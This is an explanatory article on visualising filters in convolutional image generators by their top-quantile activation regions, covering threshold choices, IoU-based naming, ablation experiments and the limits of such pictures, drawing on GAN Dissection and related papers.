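# Visualising filters in convolutional image generators by their top-quantile activation regions, and how far the pictures can be trusted

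## What does it mean to visualise a filter in an image generator?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. A convolutional generator of moderate size contains a few thousand filters. Each filter is a small set of learned weights that produces a grid of numbers used to make the image. Visualising a filter means marking where it was most active in pictures the generator has made. Nobody assigns filters to objects such as windows or trees during training, and the weights are hard for people to interpret, so researchers use the marked pictures to guess what each filter does.

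### Filters, feature maps and activations

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers and puts out another stack. Each output grid comes from one filter. The filter moves across the input one position at a time. At each position it multiplies the values in a small window, usually three cells by three, by its weights, and it does so for every grid in the input stack. The layer adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. For one filter, the value at position p is

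a(p) = φ( b + Σ w(k, d) · r(k, p + d) )

where r(k, p + d) is the value of input grid k at an offset d from p, w(k, d) is the weight for that grid and offset, b is a learned constant and φ is the nonlinear function. The sum runs over all input grids and all nine offsets. The value a(p) is the filter's activation at p, and the grid of activations that the filter produces for one image is its feature map. The weights stay the same at every position, so a local arrangement of values that gives a high activation on the left of the grid gives one on the right as well.

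Many papers use "unit" where this text uses "filter", but "unit" is the broader term. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses it for a single neuron, a single channel of a convolutional network, or any other function that returns one number for an input.

### The running example

Most of the examples below come from a generator of kitchen images that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) analysed filter by filter in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. It is a Progressive GAN, a design that Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, the discriminator scores how closely they resemble real photographs, and those scores are used to correct the generator. After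 training, the discriminator is no longer needed. The design is called "progressive" because training starts with images of 4×4 pixels and adds layers for finer detail as it goes on.

The kitchen generator was trained on photographs from LSUN, a collection with 2.21 million kitchen photographs, without labels for objects such as ovens or lamps. It turns a vector of 512 random numbers into an image of 256×256 pixels through 15 convolutional layers. The grids start small and double in width and height at each new group of layers, when the network copies every cell into a 2×2 block. The description by Bau and colleagues implies the following layout.

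| Layers | Grid of each feature map | Filters per layer | Image pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 | 64×64 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 | 32×32 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 | 16×16 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 | 8×8 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 | 4×4 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 | 2×2 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 | 1×1 |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 1×1 |

We will discuss layers 4 and 5 most often because researchers have done most of their work on objects there. A filter in layer 5 has 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights, plus its constant. Its feature map has only 256 cells, each covering 16×16 pixels of the final image. A feature map in layer 4 has 64 cells, each covering 32×32 pixels, which is a large area in a picture of a kitchen.

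### One picture

For example, the visualisation of filter 381 in the kitchen generator is a row of generated kitchens that look plausible at a glance. In each kitchen, one or more lamp shades appear at full brightness and the rest of the room is dimmed. The lamps differ between kitchens, and the bright patch moves with them.

A bright patch marks where the filter's activation is in its top 1%, measured across all positions in many images. Patches from a middle layer have soft, rounded outlines because the software enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the image. The row usually contains only the top-activating images, those on which the filter reached its highest peaks. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu et al., 2018), for example, shows the top ten from a sample of 1,000. The viewer therefore sees the filter only at its most active and can't tell from the row how it behaves on the other 990 images.

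Two other kinds of picture look similar or have similar names. A saliency map marks the parts of an input image that mattered most to one of a network's decisions, so it describes that decision rather than a filter. A synthesised maximally activating image is optimised to activate a filter as strongly as possible, so it may not resemble anything the network receives or produces in ordinary use.

### From classifiers to generators

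The practice began with classifiers, networks that take in an image and return a category. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, cut out the regions where a filter in a scene classifier was most active and asked online workers to name what the 60 strongest examples had in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' naming with an automatic comparison against images that people had already labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, and set the cut-off at the top 0.5% of each filter's activations. A year later, *GAN Dissection* extended the method to generators and added experiments that force filters on and off. It used a separate cut-off for each pairing of a filter with a category rather than a fixed share. The 2020 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) returned to a fixed share,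 now 1%, and applied it to both a classifier and a generator, so the top-1% picture of a generator's filter dates from that paper.

Filters in generators are drawn in almost the same way as filters in classifiers, but the pictures mean something different. A classifier's filter responds to a photograph it is given. Bau and colleagues found that filter 150 in a scene classifier is highly active on aeroplanes. It is fair to call this filter a detector, because one can test it on new photographs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photographs not used to train that network, a single cut-off on the filter's peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

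A generator can be split at layer 5 into a function h, which covers everything through that layer, and a function f, which covers the ten layers after it. The random vector z gives the feature maps r = h(z), and the feature maps give the image x = f(r). A filter's activation in r is computed before the image exists, so the filter is part of the computation that produces the image and cannot be detecting anything in it. Bau and colleagues make this point about filter 381 and its lamp shades, although they do so under the heading "Emergence of Object Detectors in a GAN", and the older term "detector" is still in use.

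A generator takes random vectors as input, not photographs, so nobody can test filter 381 on photographs of real lamps. Researchers can only draw more random vectors and examine the images the generator makes from them. Those images have no human labels, so a second network has to find the lamp shades in them, and any error it makes becomes an error in the account of the filter.

A harder problem is that a filter can also match an object without helping to draw it. Everything visible in x is computed from r, so r as a whole must contain the information about every lamp shade in the picture. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this at the start of *GAN Dissection* and ask how that information is spread over the filters. One filter may match lamp shades because the later layers use it to draw them, or because an earlier layer drives both this filter and others that the later layers use instead.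 The highlighted pictures would look the same in both cases.

### Three claims a viewer may draw from the picture

Someone who looks at the row of bright lamp shades may conclude that filter 381 represents lamp shades, that it acts on the bright part of the image, or that it causes lamp shades to appear. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, if nothing in the later layers depended on filter 381, its feature map would be unchanged and the bright patches would still fall on the lamps, but the filter would have no effect on any pixel.

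Writing on the subject often moves from claiming that a filter correlates with an object to claiming that it causes the object to appear. On the project page of *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) caption one example "Unit 43 draws domes". The caption is a causal claim about a single filter, although the same page later distinguishes correlation from control and the paper reports that objects tend to depend on more than one filter. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) summarises the method and calls filters "responsible for generating the object", although researchers had selected them by correlation alone.

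#### What the filter represents

This claim about matching holds if, over a large sample and not just ten chosen images, the highlighted regions fall on lamp shades and on little else. To check it, researchers locate the lamp shades with a segmentation model, a separate network that assigns each pixel of an image to one or more concepts. A concept is any human category, such as "tree" or "window", that a person can mark pixel by pixel.

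The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the highlighted region has 600 pixels, the lamp shade has 900 and they share 300, they cover 1,200 in total and the IoU is 0.25. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and it falls both when the highlight spills beyond the shade and when it misses part of it. In practice, researchers add up the shared and combined areas over the whole sample before dividing. Naming filters by such comparisons is called "dissection".

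Even when the highlighted region closely overlaps an object, it can be unclear what the filter responds to. Lamp shades are pale, bright, smooth and near the top of the room, and the activation could track any of these properties. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in vision encoders, which turn an image into a numerical description. They studied learned features of those descriptions, not filters in a generator, and found pairs of features that were active on nearly the same images and regions but stood for different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is.

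They also measured how useful the top examples are for predicting what activates a feature. A language model was given evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it more. On bird photographs, with one of the encoders, it was right 66.3% of the time when it had only the top examples and their highlighted regions, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images on which the feature was weak raised this to 73.0%, and adding reconstructions of images with the feature turned down and up raised it to 74.8%. Most of the improvement came from the images with weak activation, which take little effort to add but are missing from the standard row of pictures.

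A unit may also respond to several unrelated things, so that no single concept describes it. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on such units, gives the example of one whose strongest regions show dogs, violins and oceans. Any one-word name for such a unit is wrong, even if each highlight looks clean.

#### Where the filter acts

This is a claim about pixels, namely that changing the filter's activation would change the image inside the highlighted region and leave the rest alone. The picture cannot establish this, because the region comes from enlarging the feature map and laying it over the output, which assumes that a cell influences the patch of image directly above it. Ten convolutional layers follow layer 5. The first nine mix neighbouring cells, and the last only combines the values at each pixel into a colour. A cell's influence can spread well outside its own patch, or later layers can cancel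 it.

Evidence of a filter's effect on the image has to come from the output. One way to measure that effect is to switch filters off and record how each pixel changes. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* for a small generator of faces with 1,987 filters. They disabled many combinations of filters and averaged each filter's contribution to each pixel over those combinations. The resulting maps are the same size as the image and could be mistaken for activation pictures, but they show each filter's effect on the output.

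#### What the filter causes

The causal claim is that lamp shades are in the image because the filter was active. The two standard interventions for testing it are ablation and insertion. Ablation sets a filter's activation to zero, at every position or at chosen ones, runs the remaining layers as before and compares the new image with the original. Insertion sets the activation to a high value at chosen positions and makes the same comparison. Neither requires retraining. *GAN Dissection* (Bau et al.) says that a set of filters causes an object if the object appears under insertion and disappears under ablation. It measures this with the average causal effect (ACE), which is how much more of the object the segmentation model finds when the set is on than when it is off, averaged over images and positions.

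Both interventions are limited by how the generator works. Karras and colleagues use a nonlinear function that shrinks negative sums to a fifth of their size instead of removing them, so a filter in this generator can have negative activations. Ablation, which sets the filter to zero, therefore raises its value at those positions. If a lamp shade survives ablation, the filter may have had nothing to do with lamps, or other filters may have been enough to draw the lamp without it. For that reason, most experiments on generators switch about twenty filters together, so their results describe the group, while the picture that prompted the experiment showed a single filter.

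## How is the threshold set and the region drawn?

Making the pictures requires no labels or further training. The main choice is the threshold above which an activation counts as high. Papers differ on how to set this threshold and on whether to enlarge the feature map before or after applying it. Both choices change which parts of the image stay bright.

### The procedure

For a filter in layer 5 of the kitchen generator, the steps are as follows.

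1. Draw 1,000 random input vectors and run the generator on each.
2. Record the filter's feature map for every image. This gives 1,000 grids of 16×16 activations.
3. Pool all the activations and find the level that only the top 1% exceed. This level is the top-quantile threshold.
4. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, 256×256, by bilinear interpolation.
5. Darken the image wherever the enlarged map does not exceed the threshold. The part that stays bright is the highlighted region.
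6. Rank the images by the filter's peak activation, which is the highest single value in each feature map, and show the first few.

A sample of 1,000 images is common but not standard. The example run in Ecosyste.ms' *GANDissect*, a catalogue entry for a copy of the *GAN Dissection* software, uses 1,000 images on a living-room generator. According to the entry, running time grows in proportion to sample size.

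Bilinear interpolation is weighted averaging. The software places each activation at the centre of its cell's patch of 16×16 pixels and fills in the pixels between the centres. Take a pixel that lies a fraction s of the way across and a fraction q of the way down between four neighbouring centres, with activations a₁ and a₂ in the upper row and a₃ and a₄ in the lower row. Its value is

(1 − s)(1 − q)·a₁ + s(1 − q)·a₂ + (1 − s)q·a₃ + s·q·a₄

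An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so enlargement adds no peaks and no detail.

In *Network Dissection*, which studies classifiers, Bau and colleagues anchor each cell's value at the centre of the filter's receptive field, because that field is the part of the input photograph that can affect the cell. This reason doesn't apply to a generator, where the picture is the output, so laying a cell over the matching patch of the picture is only a convention.

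Ranking by peak activation can place an image with one very active cell above an image in which the filter is active over a much larger area. If a filter reaches 12 in one cell of one kitchen and 10 in 64 cells of another, the first kitchen ranks higher. Papers also differ in the fraction of images they select. Ten images from 1,000 are the top 1%, while Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) picked 20 from 20,000, the top 0.1%. Their paper, *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, looks for filters that produce visible flaws in Progressive GANs, the same design as the kitchen generator.

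### The definition in the PNAS paper

Bau and colleagues define the threshold in the PNAS paper as

t(u) = the largest t for which P[ a(u, x, p) > t ] ≥ 0.01

Here a(u, x, p) is the activation of filter u at position p in image x. For a low-resolution filter, the positions are those of the enlarged map. P is the share of all positions in all images where the statement in brackets is true, and t is a candidate level. Raising t shrinks this share, so t(u), the largest t that leaves at least 1% of positions above it, is the level with 1% above it. The highlighted region in image x is the set of positions p where a(u, x, p) > t(u).

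Each filter has one threshold for all images. The regions above it cover 1% of the total area of the sample, not 1% of each image, so a few images can contain all of them.

With 1,000 images and a 16×16 map, there are 256,000 activations, one per cell, and 2,560 of them are above the top-1% threshold. That averages about 2.6 cells per image. Suppose the filter fills 64 cells, a quarter of the image, whenever it is strongly active. Then 40 images contain all 2,560 cells, and the other 960 have no highlighted region. A viewer shown ten of those 40 images would see the filter cover a quarter of each one.

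The allowance matches the filter's behaviour only because of the numbers chosen for this example. In general, a fixed share hides some of the strong activity of a filter that is often active, and highlights weak activity in a filter that rarely is. If the filter filled 64 cells in 100 images, 6,400 cells would be strongly active and 3,840 of them would stay dark. Some of those images could show no highlight at all, even though the filter was doing the same thing in them only slightly less strongly. If it filled 64 cells in only five images, it would fill 320 cells, and the remaining 2,240 bright cells would have to come from places where it was only weakly active.

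The threshold is also less precise than one computed from 256,000 independent values, because activations within an image are correlated. In the example above, about 4% of images contain the feature, so the number in a new sample of 1,000 would typically differ from 40 by about six by chance. If 46 images contained it, they would hold 2,944 strongly active cells, and 384 of those would fall below the new threshold. If all the cells were independent, the count above a fixed level would typically vary by about 50. For filters that are active in large patches, the threshold's precision depends more on the number of images than on the number of activations.

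### Other ways to choose the level

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of *Network Dissection*, kept the earlier paper's share of 0.5%. In the 16×16 example, 0.5% halves the allowance to 1,280 cells, which 20 images with 64 active cells each would use up. Neither paper derives 0.5% from a principle, nor does the PNAS paper derive its 1% from one. A different threshold can change a filter's label, and a fixed share limits the IoU the filter can reach with a large object.

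The separate level that Bau and colleagues use in *GAN Dissection* for each pairing of a filter with a concept is the one at which the highlighted region and the concept's region are most informative about each other. The measure is the information quality ratio:

information quality ratio = I(A; C) / H(A, C)

A records whether the enlarged feature map exceeds the level at a pixel, and C records whether the pixel belongs to the concept. The joint entropy H(A, C) measures the total uncertainty about A and C together. The mutual information I(A; C) measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio I(A; C)/H(A, C) is 0 when A and C are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

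As an example, take 1,000 pixels of which 100 show a tree, and a level that 100 pixels exceed.

| | Tree | No tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the level | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not above the level | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The entropy of a set of shares is the sum of −share × log₂(share). For the four inner cells (0.06, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.86) it is 0.802 bits. For A alone, with shares 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.469 bits, and C has the same value. The mutual information is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint one:

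I = 0.469 + 0.469 − 0.802 = 0.136 bits

The information quality ratio is 0.136 / 0.802, or about 0.17.

If the level is raised until only ten pixels exceed it (the top 1%), and nine of them show a tree, the region becomes more accurate, with 90% of it tree instead of 60%. But it misses 91 of the 100 tree pixels, and the ratio falls to about 0.05. The method in *GAN Dissection* would select the lower level, which gives ten times as much bright area as the higher one for the same filter and images.

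When the threshold depends on a concept, the highlighted region can grow to the size of a large object, such as a sofa or a tree. But the region then already reflects a guess about what the filter represents, which is easy to miss when looking at the pictures. The same filter would have a different outline if someone paired it with "ceiling" instead of "sofa". A region drawn at a fixed quantile uses no concept, so it is better evidence of what the filter matches.

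Choosing a separate level for each concept also requires a much larger search. The segmentation model in *GAN Dissection* covers 336 object classes, 29 parts and 25 materials. With one level for each pair of filter and concept, a layer of 512 filters needs almost 200,000 levels, not counting the extra part classes the paper creates by splitting each object into halves. Bau and colleagues chose the levels on a separate validation set, which guards against fitting them to accidents of the images used for scoring. An implementation also has to exclude reversed matches, because a filter that exceeded the level everywhere except on trees would have a ratio of 1 even though the highlighted region contained no tree.

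The threshold is a software setting that accepts either a share between 0 and 1 or "iqr", for information quality ratio, according to Ecosyste.ms. Two pictures of the same filter from the same program may therefore follow different rules, so the caption needs to state which rule was used.

### Enlarging before or after the cut

Most of these papers enlarge the feature map and then apply the threshold. Tousi and colleagues instead threshold the small map, at the level that 0.5% of activations exceed, and then enlarge the result.

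The difference is largest for an isolated cell. Suppose one cell in a 16×16 map is active, every other cell is zero and the threshold is 5. The cell covers 256 pixels of the image. Thresholding first turns the map into a mask with a single 1. Bilinear enlargement then gives the mask's edges values between 0 and 1, so a sharp outline requires a second threshold. The table below sets that second threshold at one half and counts the bright pixels.

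| Activation of the cell | Pixels if enlarged first | Pixels if thresholded first |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0 | 164 |
| 5.5 | 4 | 164 |
| 10 | 164 | 164 |
| 50 | 684 | 164 |

When enlargement comes before thresholding, a cell slightly above the threshold can disappear, because even the pixels closest to its centre include a little of the neighbouring zeros. A very active cell spreads over its neighbours' patches. The size of a bright patch therefore depends on both how many cells are active and how active they are. When thresholding comes first, the size depends only on which cells exceed the threshold, and the picture no longer shows how active they are.

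When a filter is active over a block of 64 cells, the two orders differ mainly along the edge of the block. That edge still matters in early layers because their cells cover many pixels. A cell in layer 4, for example, is 32 pixels wide. In layers 13 and 14, the feature map is already the size of the image, so the order makes no difference.

The level also depends on whether it is computed from the small map or the enlarged one. *Network Dissection* computes it from the small map and applies it to the enlarged one, so the share of bright pixels can differ from 0.5%, as the isolated cells in the table show. The PNAS definition uses the enlarged map for both steps, so the bright pixels make up 1% of the sample by construction.

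| Work | Level | Values used to find it | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues | Top 0.5% for each filter | Small map | Enlarge, then threshold |
| *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues | Highest information quality ratio for each filter and concept | Enlarged map | Enlarge, then threshold |
| PNAS paper, Bau and colleagues | Top 1% for each filter | Enlarged map | Enlarge, then threshold |
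| Tousi and colleagues | Top 0.5% for each filter | Small map | Threshold, then enlarge |

### What a fixed share implies

Every filter whose activations vary gets about the same total bright area, whether or not it has any recognisable meaning. A filter whose 256,000 activations are independent random noise still has 2,560 cells above its threshold. The chance that an image contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, so roughly 920 images show at least one bright speck. The filter with blocks of 64 cells has the same total, concentrated in 40 images. Only the arrangement of the bright area can therefore show whether a filter is meaningful.

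The threshold also depends on the sample. If someone kept only kitchens with large windows, a filter that responds to windows would be strongly active in more of the sample, and its threshold would rise. Some parts of windows that were bright in the full sample would go dark, although neither the filter nor those images had changed. For the same reason, equally large bright regions for a filter in a church generator and one in a kitchen generator do not show that the two filters are equally active.

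Multiplying a filter's activations by a positive constant doesn't change the picture, because the threshold is multiplied by the same constant and the same positions exceed it. This is useful because filters differ in scale for reasons that may have nothing to do with importance. In the PNAS paper, for example, Bau and colleagues test one filter of the kitchen generator as a window classifier with a cut-off of 8.03 on its peak activation, while the cut-off for the aeroplane filter in their classifier is 23.4. The higher cut-off does not make the aeroplane filter about three times as active in any useful sense. The drawback is that a filter whose activations stay between −0.001 and 0.001 gets as bright a picture as one that reaches 50.

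The constant has to be the same at every position, and pixelwise normalisation in Progressive GANs breaks this condition. It divides the activations of all filters at a position by a measure of their overall size there. If a filter has activation 8 where that size is 4, and activation 6 where it is 2, the normalised values are 2 and 3, so the order reverses. Pictures drawn from activations recorded before and after normalisation can therefore highlight different places, and anyone reproducing a picture needs to know where in the layer to record.

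The generator's nonlinear function, a leaky rectified linear unit, shrinks negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because this preserves the order of the values, the same cells of the small map make up the top 1% whether one records activations before or after the function. The function also rarely gives two positions exactly the same value, so the 1% level is well defined for nearly every filter. If fewer than 1% of a filter's activations are positive, however, its threshold is negative, and the bright region includes places where the activation is below zero.

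Classifiers such as the one in the PNAS paper use a function that sets every negative sum to zero. A filter's output can then be zero at more than 99% of positions, in which case no level has exactly 1% of the values above it. Under the PNAS definition, the threshold becomes zero and the highlighted region shrinks to the few positions with positive values. *Network Dissection* also highlights values equal to the threshold, so a threshold of zero would highlight the whole image. The equal-area property is therefore more reliable in this generator than in the classifiers researchers first developed the method for.

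In the generator, the picture never shows strongly negative activations, even though they feed into the next layer. A cell at −2 with a weight of −3 adds 6 to a sum in the next layer, as much as a cell at 2 with a weight of 3. The procedure darkens the cell at −2 along with the background. To see where a filter is most negative, one has to reverse the sign of its feature map and run the procedure again.

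## How does a filter get its name, and how good is the match?

In dissection, a filter takes the name of the concept with which its highlighted regions have the highest IoU. Both GAN papers use this method but set the threshold differently, which changes what an IoU score means.

### Scoring a filter against every concept

In the PNAS paper, Bau and colleagues use a segmentation model called Unified Perceptual Parsing, whose training data were labelled photographs of scenes. The score of filter u for concept c is the IoU over the whole sample:

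IoU(u, c) = P[ a(u, x, p) > t(u) and s(c, x, p) = 1 ] / P[ a(u, x, p) > t(u) or s(c, x, p) = 1 ]

Here s(c, x, p) is 1 if the model finds concept c at position p of image x, and P is again the share of all positions in all images. Bau and colleagues compute the score for 1,825 concepts and leave out filters whose best score is below 4%.

They list 335 object classes, 1,452 object parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, which add up to 1,823 concepts. Most of the parts are the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object, which would account for 1,340 of the 1,452. A filter labelled as a part of an oven may therefore track the oven's upper half rather than a door or a handle.

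The best-known scores come from Bau and colleagues' *GAN Dissection*. Filter 65 in layer 3 of a dining-room generator has an IoU of 0.34 with tables, and filter 37 in layer 4 of a living-room generator has an IoU of 0.29 with sofas. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so filter 65 doesn't simply follow one pattern of pixels.

Neither filter is the only one that matches its object. In the same layers, 31 of 512 filters match tables or parts of tables, and 65 of 512 match sofas. This sharing keeps scores low. If a filter covered a tenth of all the sofa area and nothing else, its IoU with "sofa" would be only 0.10, because the union would include the other nine tenths.

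### From early to late layers

In layer 5 of the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues report 19 filters that match objects, 41 that match parts, one that matches a material and six that match colours. If these numbers count filters, as the wording suggests, 67 of the 512 filters (13%) have names and 445 do not. But they may count distinct concepts, because the paper also says that concepts such as "oven" and "chair" match many filters, and it counts distinct concepts when it describes the classifier. In that case, more than 67 filters have names.

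Layer 5 matches more kinds of object and part than any other layer in this generator. The living-room generator in *GAN Dissection* has a similar pattern. In its first convolutional layer, Bau and colleagues found almost no filters that match objects, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 6 match the widest variety of objects. From layer 10 onwards, filters mostly match materials, edges and colours.

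The first layers may score low because their filters do not correspond to objects, or because their grids are too coarse to show any match. A layer 1 feature map has only 16 cells, so even a filter that tracked lamps closely would outline a small lamp poorly.

In the PNAS paper's classifier, object matches are most common in the last convolutional layer, which matches 51 object classes and 22 kinds of part. In the kitchen generator, they peak in the middle of the network, and parts outnumber objects. The method alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because Bau and colleagues used the same concepts and the same 1% rule for both networks. The method does favour parts, since a 1% region is usually closer in size to half an oven than to a whole one, and the concept list contains four times as many parts as objects.

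The names also depend on the type of scene the generator produces. *GAN Dissection* describes filters for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools in a kitchen generator, and separate filters for a person's head and body in a conference room generator.

### What the score can reach

The figures in this part are derivations from the definition of IoU, not published measurements.

Suppose the highlighted region covers a share q of all pixels and the concept covers a share c. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two, and the combined area can't be smaller than the larger. Therefore

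IoU ≤ min(q, c) / max(q, c)

In the PNAS paper q is 0.01, so a concept that covers a fraction c of the sample's pixels has a maximum score of 0.01/c when c is above 0.01. A concept that covers more than a quarter of the pixels therefore cannot reach the 4% cut-off, however closely the filter follows it. If walls made up 30% of the kitchen images, a filter highlighted only on walls would score at most 0.033 for "wall". It would then be named after something smaller or have no name.

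A concept also can't reach the cut-off if it covers less than 0.04% of the total image area, or about 26 pixels per image on average.

The chance level is the score of a region that has nothing to do with the concept. If the two are independent, they overlap on a share qc of the pixels, and

chance IoU = qc / (q + c − qc)

When q is 0.01, the chance level is always below 0.01. The table compares it with the highest possible score and gives the share of the highlighted region that must lie on the concept for the score to reach 4%.

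| Share of all pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Chance IoU | Share of the highlight that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.001 | 4% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.008 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.009 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 81% |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.010 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.010 | impossible |

The same cut-off is lenient for small concepts and strict for large ones. If lamps cover 1% of the kitchen pixels, a filter can be named "lamp" even when 92% of its highlighted area falls on other things. If a concept covers 20% of the pixels, four fifths of the highlighted area must fall on it.

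A score of 4% is at least four times the chance level, but an unrelated filter could still get a name by luck because each name is the best match out of 1,825 concepts. If such a filter had a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing the cut-off with any one concept, and the concepts were independent, it would get a name 84% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁸²⁵). The real figure is probably lower because many concepts overlap and many others rarely appear in kitchens.

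The formula also ignores position. Ceilings are nearly always at the top, so a filter that was active along the top edge of every image would score above chance for "ceiling" without responding to ceilings. A better baseline would compare the filter's region in one image with the segmentation of a different image. This keeps the objects' usual positions but removes the link between the filter's region and the particular scene.

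One published experiment gives a rough idea of how many names arise without meaningful filters. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 filters in a classifier's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original filters, so most of the names depended on the individual filters.

### Why the two GAN papers' scores are not comparable

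*GAN Dissection* fits the threshold to each concept, which allows much higher scores than a fixed 1% region. With a 1% region, an IoU of 0.34 is possible only for a concept that covers less than 3% of all pixels. If tables covered 15% of the dining-room images, filter 65 could score no more than 0.07 under the PNAS rule, even though the filter itself had not changed.

*GAN Dissection* also uses different cut-offs. It counts a filter as a match if the IoU is above 0.05 and the region and the segmentation agree on more than 75% of pixels. If a concept and an unrelated region each cover 10% of the pixels, the formula above gives an IoU of 0.053. The two also agree on 82% of pixels, mostly pixels that neither covers, so the pair passes both tests by chance. For concepts of this size, a score of 0.05 in *GAN Dissection* is weaker evidence than 0.04 in the PNAS paper, although the sofa and table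 filters score far above either level.

### Criticism of the 4% cut-off

The cut-off of 0.04 comes from *Network Dissection*, which gives no reason for choosing that number. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) calls it "surprisingly low". He points out that even the best examples in *Network Dissection* have an IoU of only about 30%, and that even in the network with the most matches, most filters don't reach 4% for any concept. He also objects that a match in position gives no information about what a filter does in the network. He is more favourable to *GAN Dissection* on that point because it manipulates filters and observes the result.

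Bau and colleagues had already defended the cut-off, writing that a different one changes how many filters count as detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This is a reasonable defence for comparing how many matching filters two networks have, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular filter deserves the name "lamp".

Freiesleben is right that the number lacks a justification, but a low IoU does not always mean a poor match. *Network Dissection* highlights about 0.5% of the area, so a filter whose highlight lies entirely on an object that covers 5% of the pixels scores about 0.10. The IoU would be easier to interpret if papers also reported what fraction of the highlighted area lies on the concept and what fraction of the sample the concept covers.

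Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested some of the names directly in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They recorded how strongly ImageNet photographs activated the filters with the highest dissection scores for "bus" in three classifiers. Buses activated the filters more than other objects on average. But buses made up less than 75% of the 60 most activating photographs in all three classifiers, below a level that earlier researchers had required of an "object detector", and in at least one case there were no buses among the 60. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a bus in the background of a photograph labelled as something else would count as an error. Even so, the result suggests that the filter with the highest score for "bus" is not necessarily a bus detector. Gale and colleagues did not test generators and mention them as future work.

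### Errors in the segmentation model

According to Bau and colleagues, the segmentation model's mean IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These are averages over many classes, and the model may do much better on common objects such as tables. But even a filter that perfectly matched the true outline of an average object class would score only about 0.23 against this model.

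Errors can also raise a score. If the model regularly mistakes a certain pale texture for a curtain, a filter that is active on that texture will match "curtain" well. A larger sample won't fix this, because the mistake recurs whenever the texture appears.

The problem is worst when the generated images look unrealistic, because the segmentation model was built for photographs. Bau and colleagues give examples from a bedroom generator that Karras and colleagues had trained for comparison with their own, using an older method called WGAN-GP. Its distorted images confused the segmentation model, so the analysis reported filters for "sky", "ground" and "building".

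To remedy this, they leave out filters that are most active on unrealistic images. They measure realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. In a closely related procedure, they generate 200,000 images, select the 10,000 on which a filter is most active and compute the FID between these and 50,000 real photographs. For the bedroom generator, they ignore filters with an FID of 55 or higher, and the implausible names disappear. They note that the right limit depends on the kind of images.

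This step removes the filters whose names are least reliable, but it doesn't correct the segmentation of the images that remain. Segmentation errors also complicate comparisons between generators. *GAN Dissection* reports the effects of two changes that Karras and colleagues made to the training of Progressive GANs. Letting the discriminator compare images within a batch raised the number of matched object, part and material types by more than 40%, and pixelwise normalisation raised the number of matching filters by 19%. Bau and colleagues take this to mean that better generators have more interpretable filters. Part of the increase could instead come from the segmentation model, which should make fewer mistakes on more realistic images.

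### How people name the same filters

To check the automatic names, Bau and colleagues asked online workers to name all 512 filters in layer 4 of a living-room generator. Each worker saw a filter's top-activating images with the regions highlighted and described the regions in one or two words. Every filter received five to nine descriptions, 3,728 in total. A second group of workers then judged whether the human and automatic names were accurate.

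| Filters in layer 4 | Number |
|---|---|
| All filters | 512 |
| At least half of the workers used the same word | 201 |
| Of these, dissection also gave a name (IoU above 0.05) | 154 |
| Of these, the same word as the workers' | 104 |
| Of the 154, most raters judged the automatic name accurate | 149 |

Most of the 50 names that differ from the workers' names are close to them. Dissection gave "ottoman" where the workers wrote "sofa", "curtain" for "window" and "painting" for "picture".

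The 149 accurate names are 97% of the 154, a good result for the filters it covers, but 74% of the 201 filters that people could agree on and 29% of the layer. The workers reached no consensus on the other 311 filters, and the study doesn't report how good the automatic names were for those. A filter picked at random from this layer is therefore more likely than not to be one that people describe in different ways.

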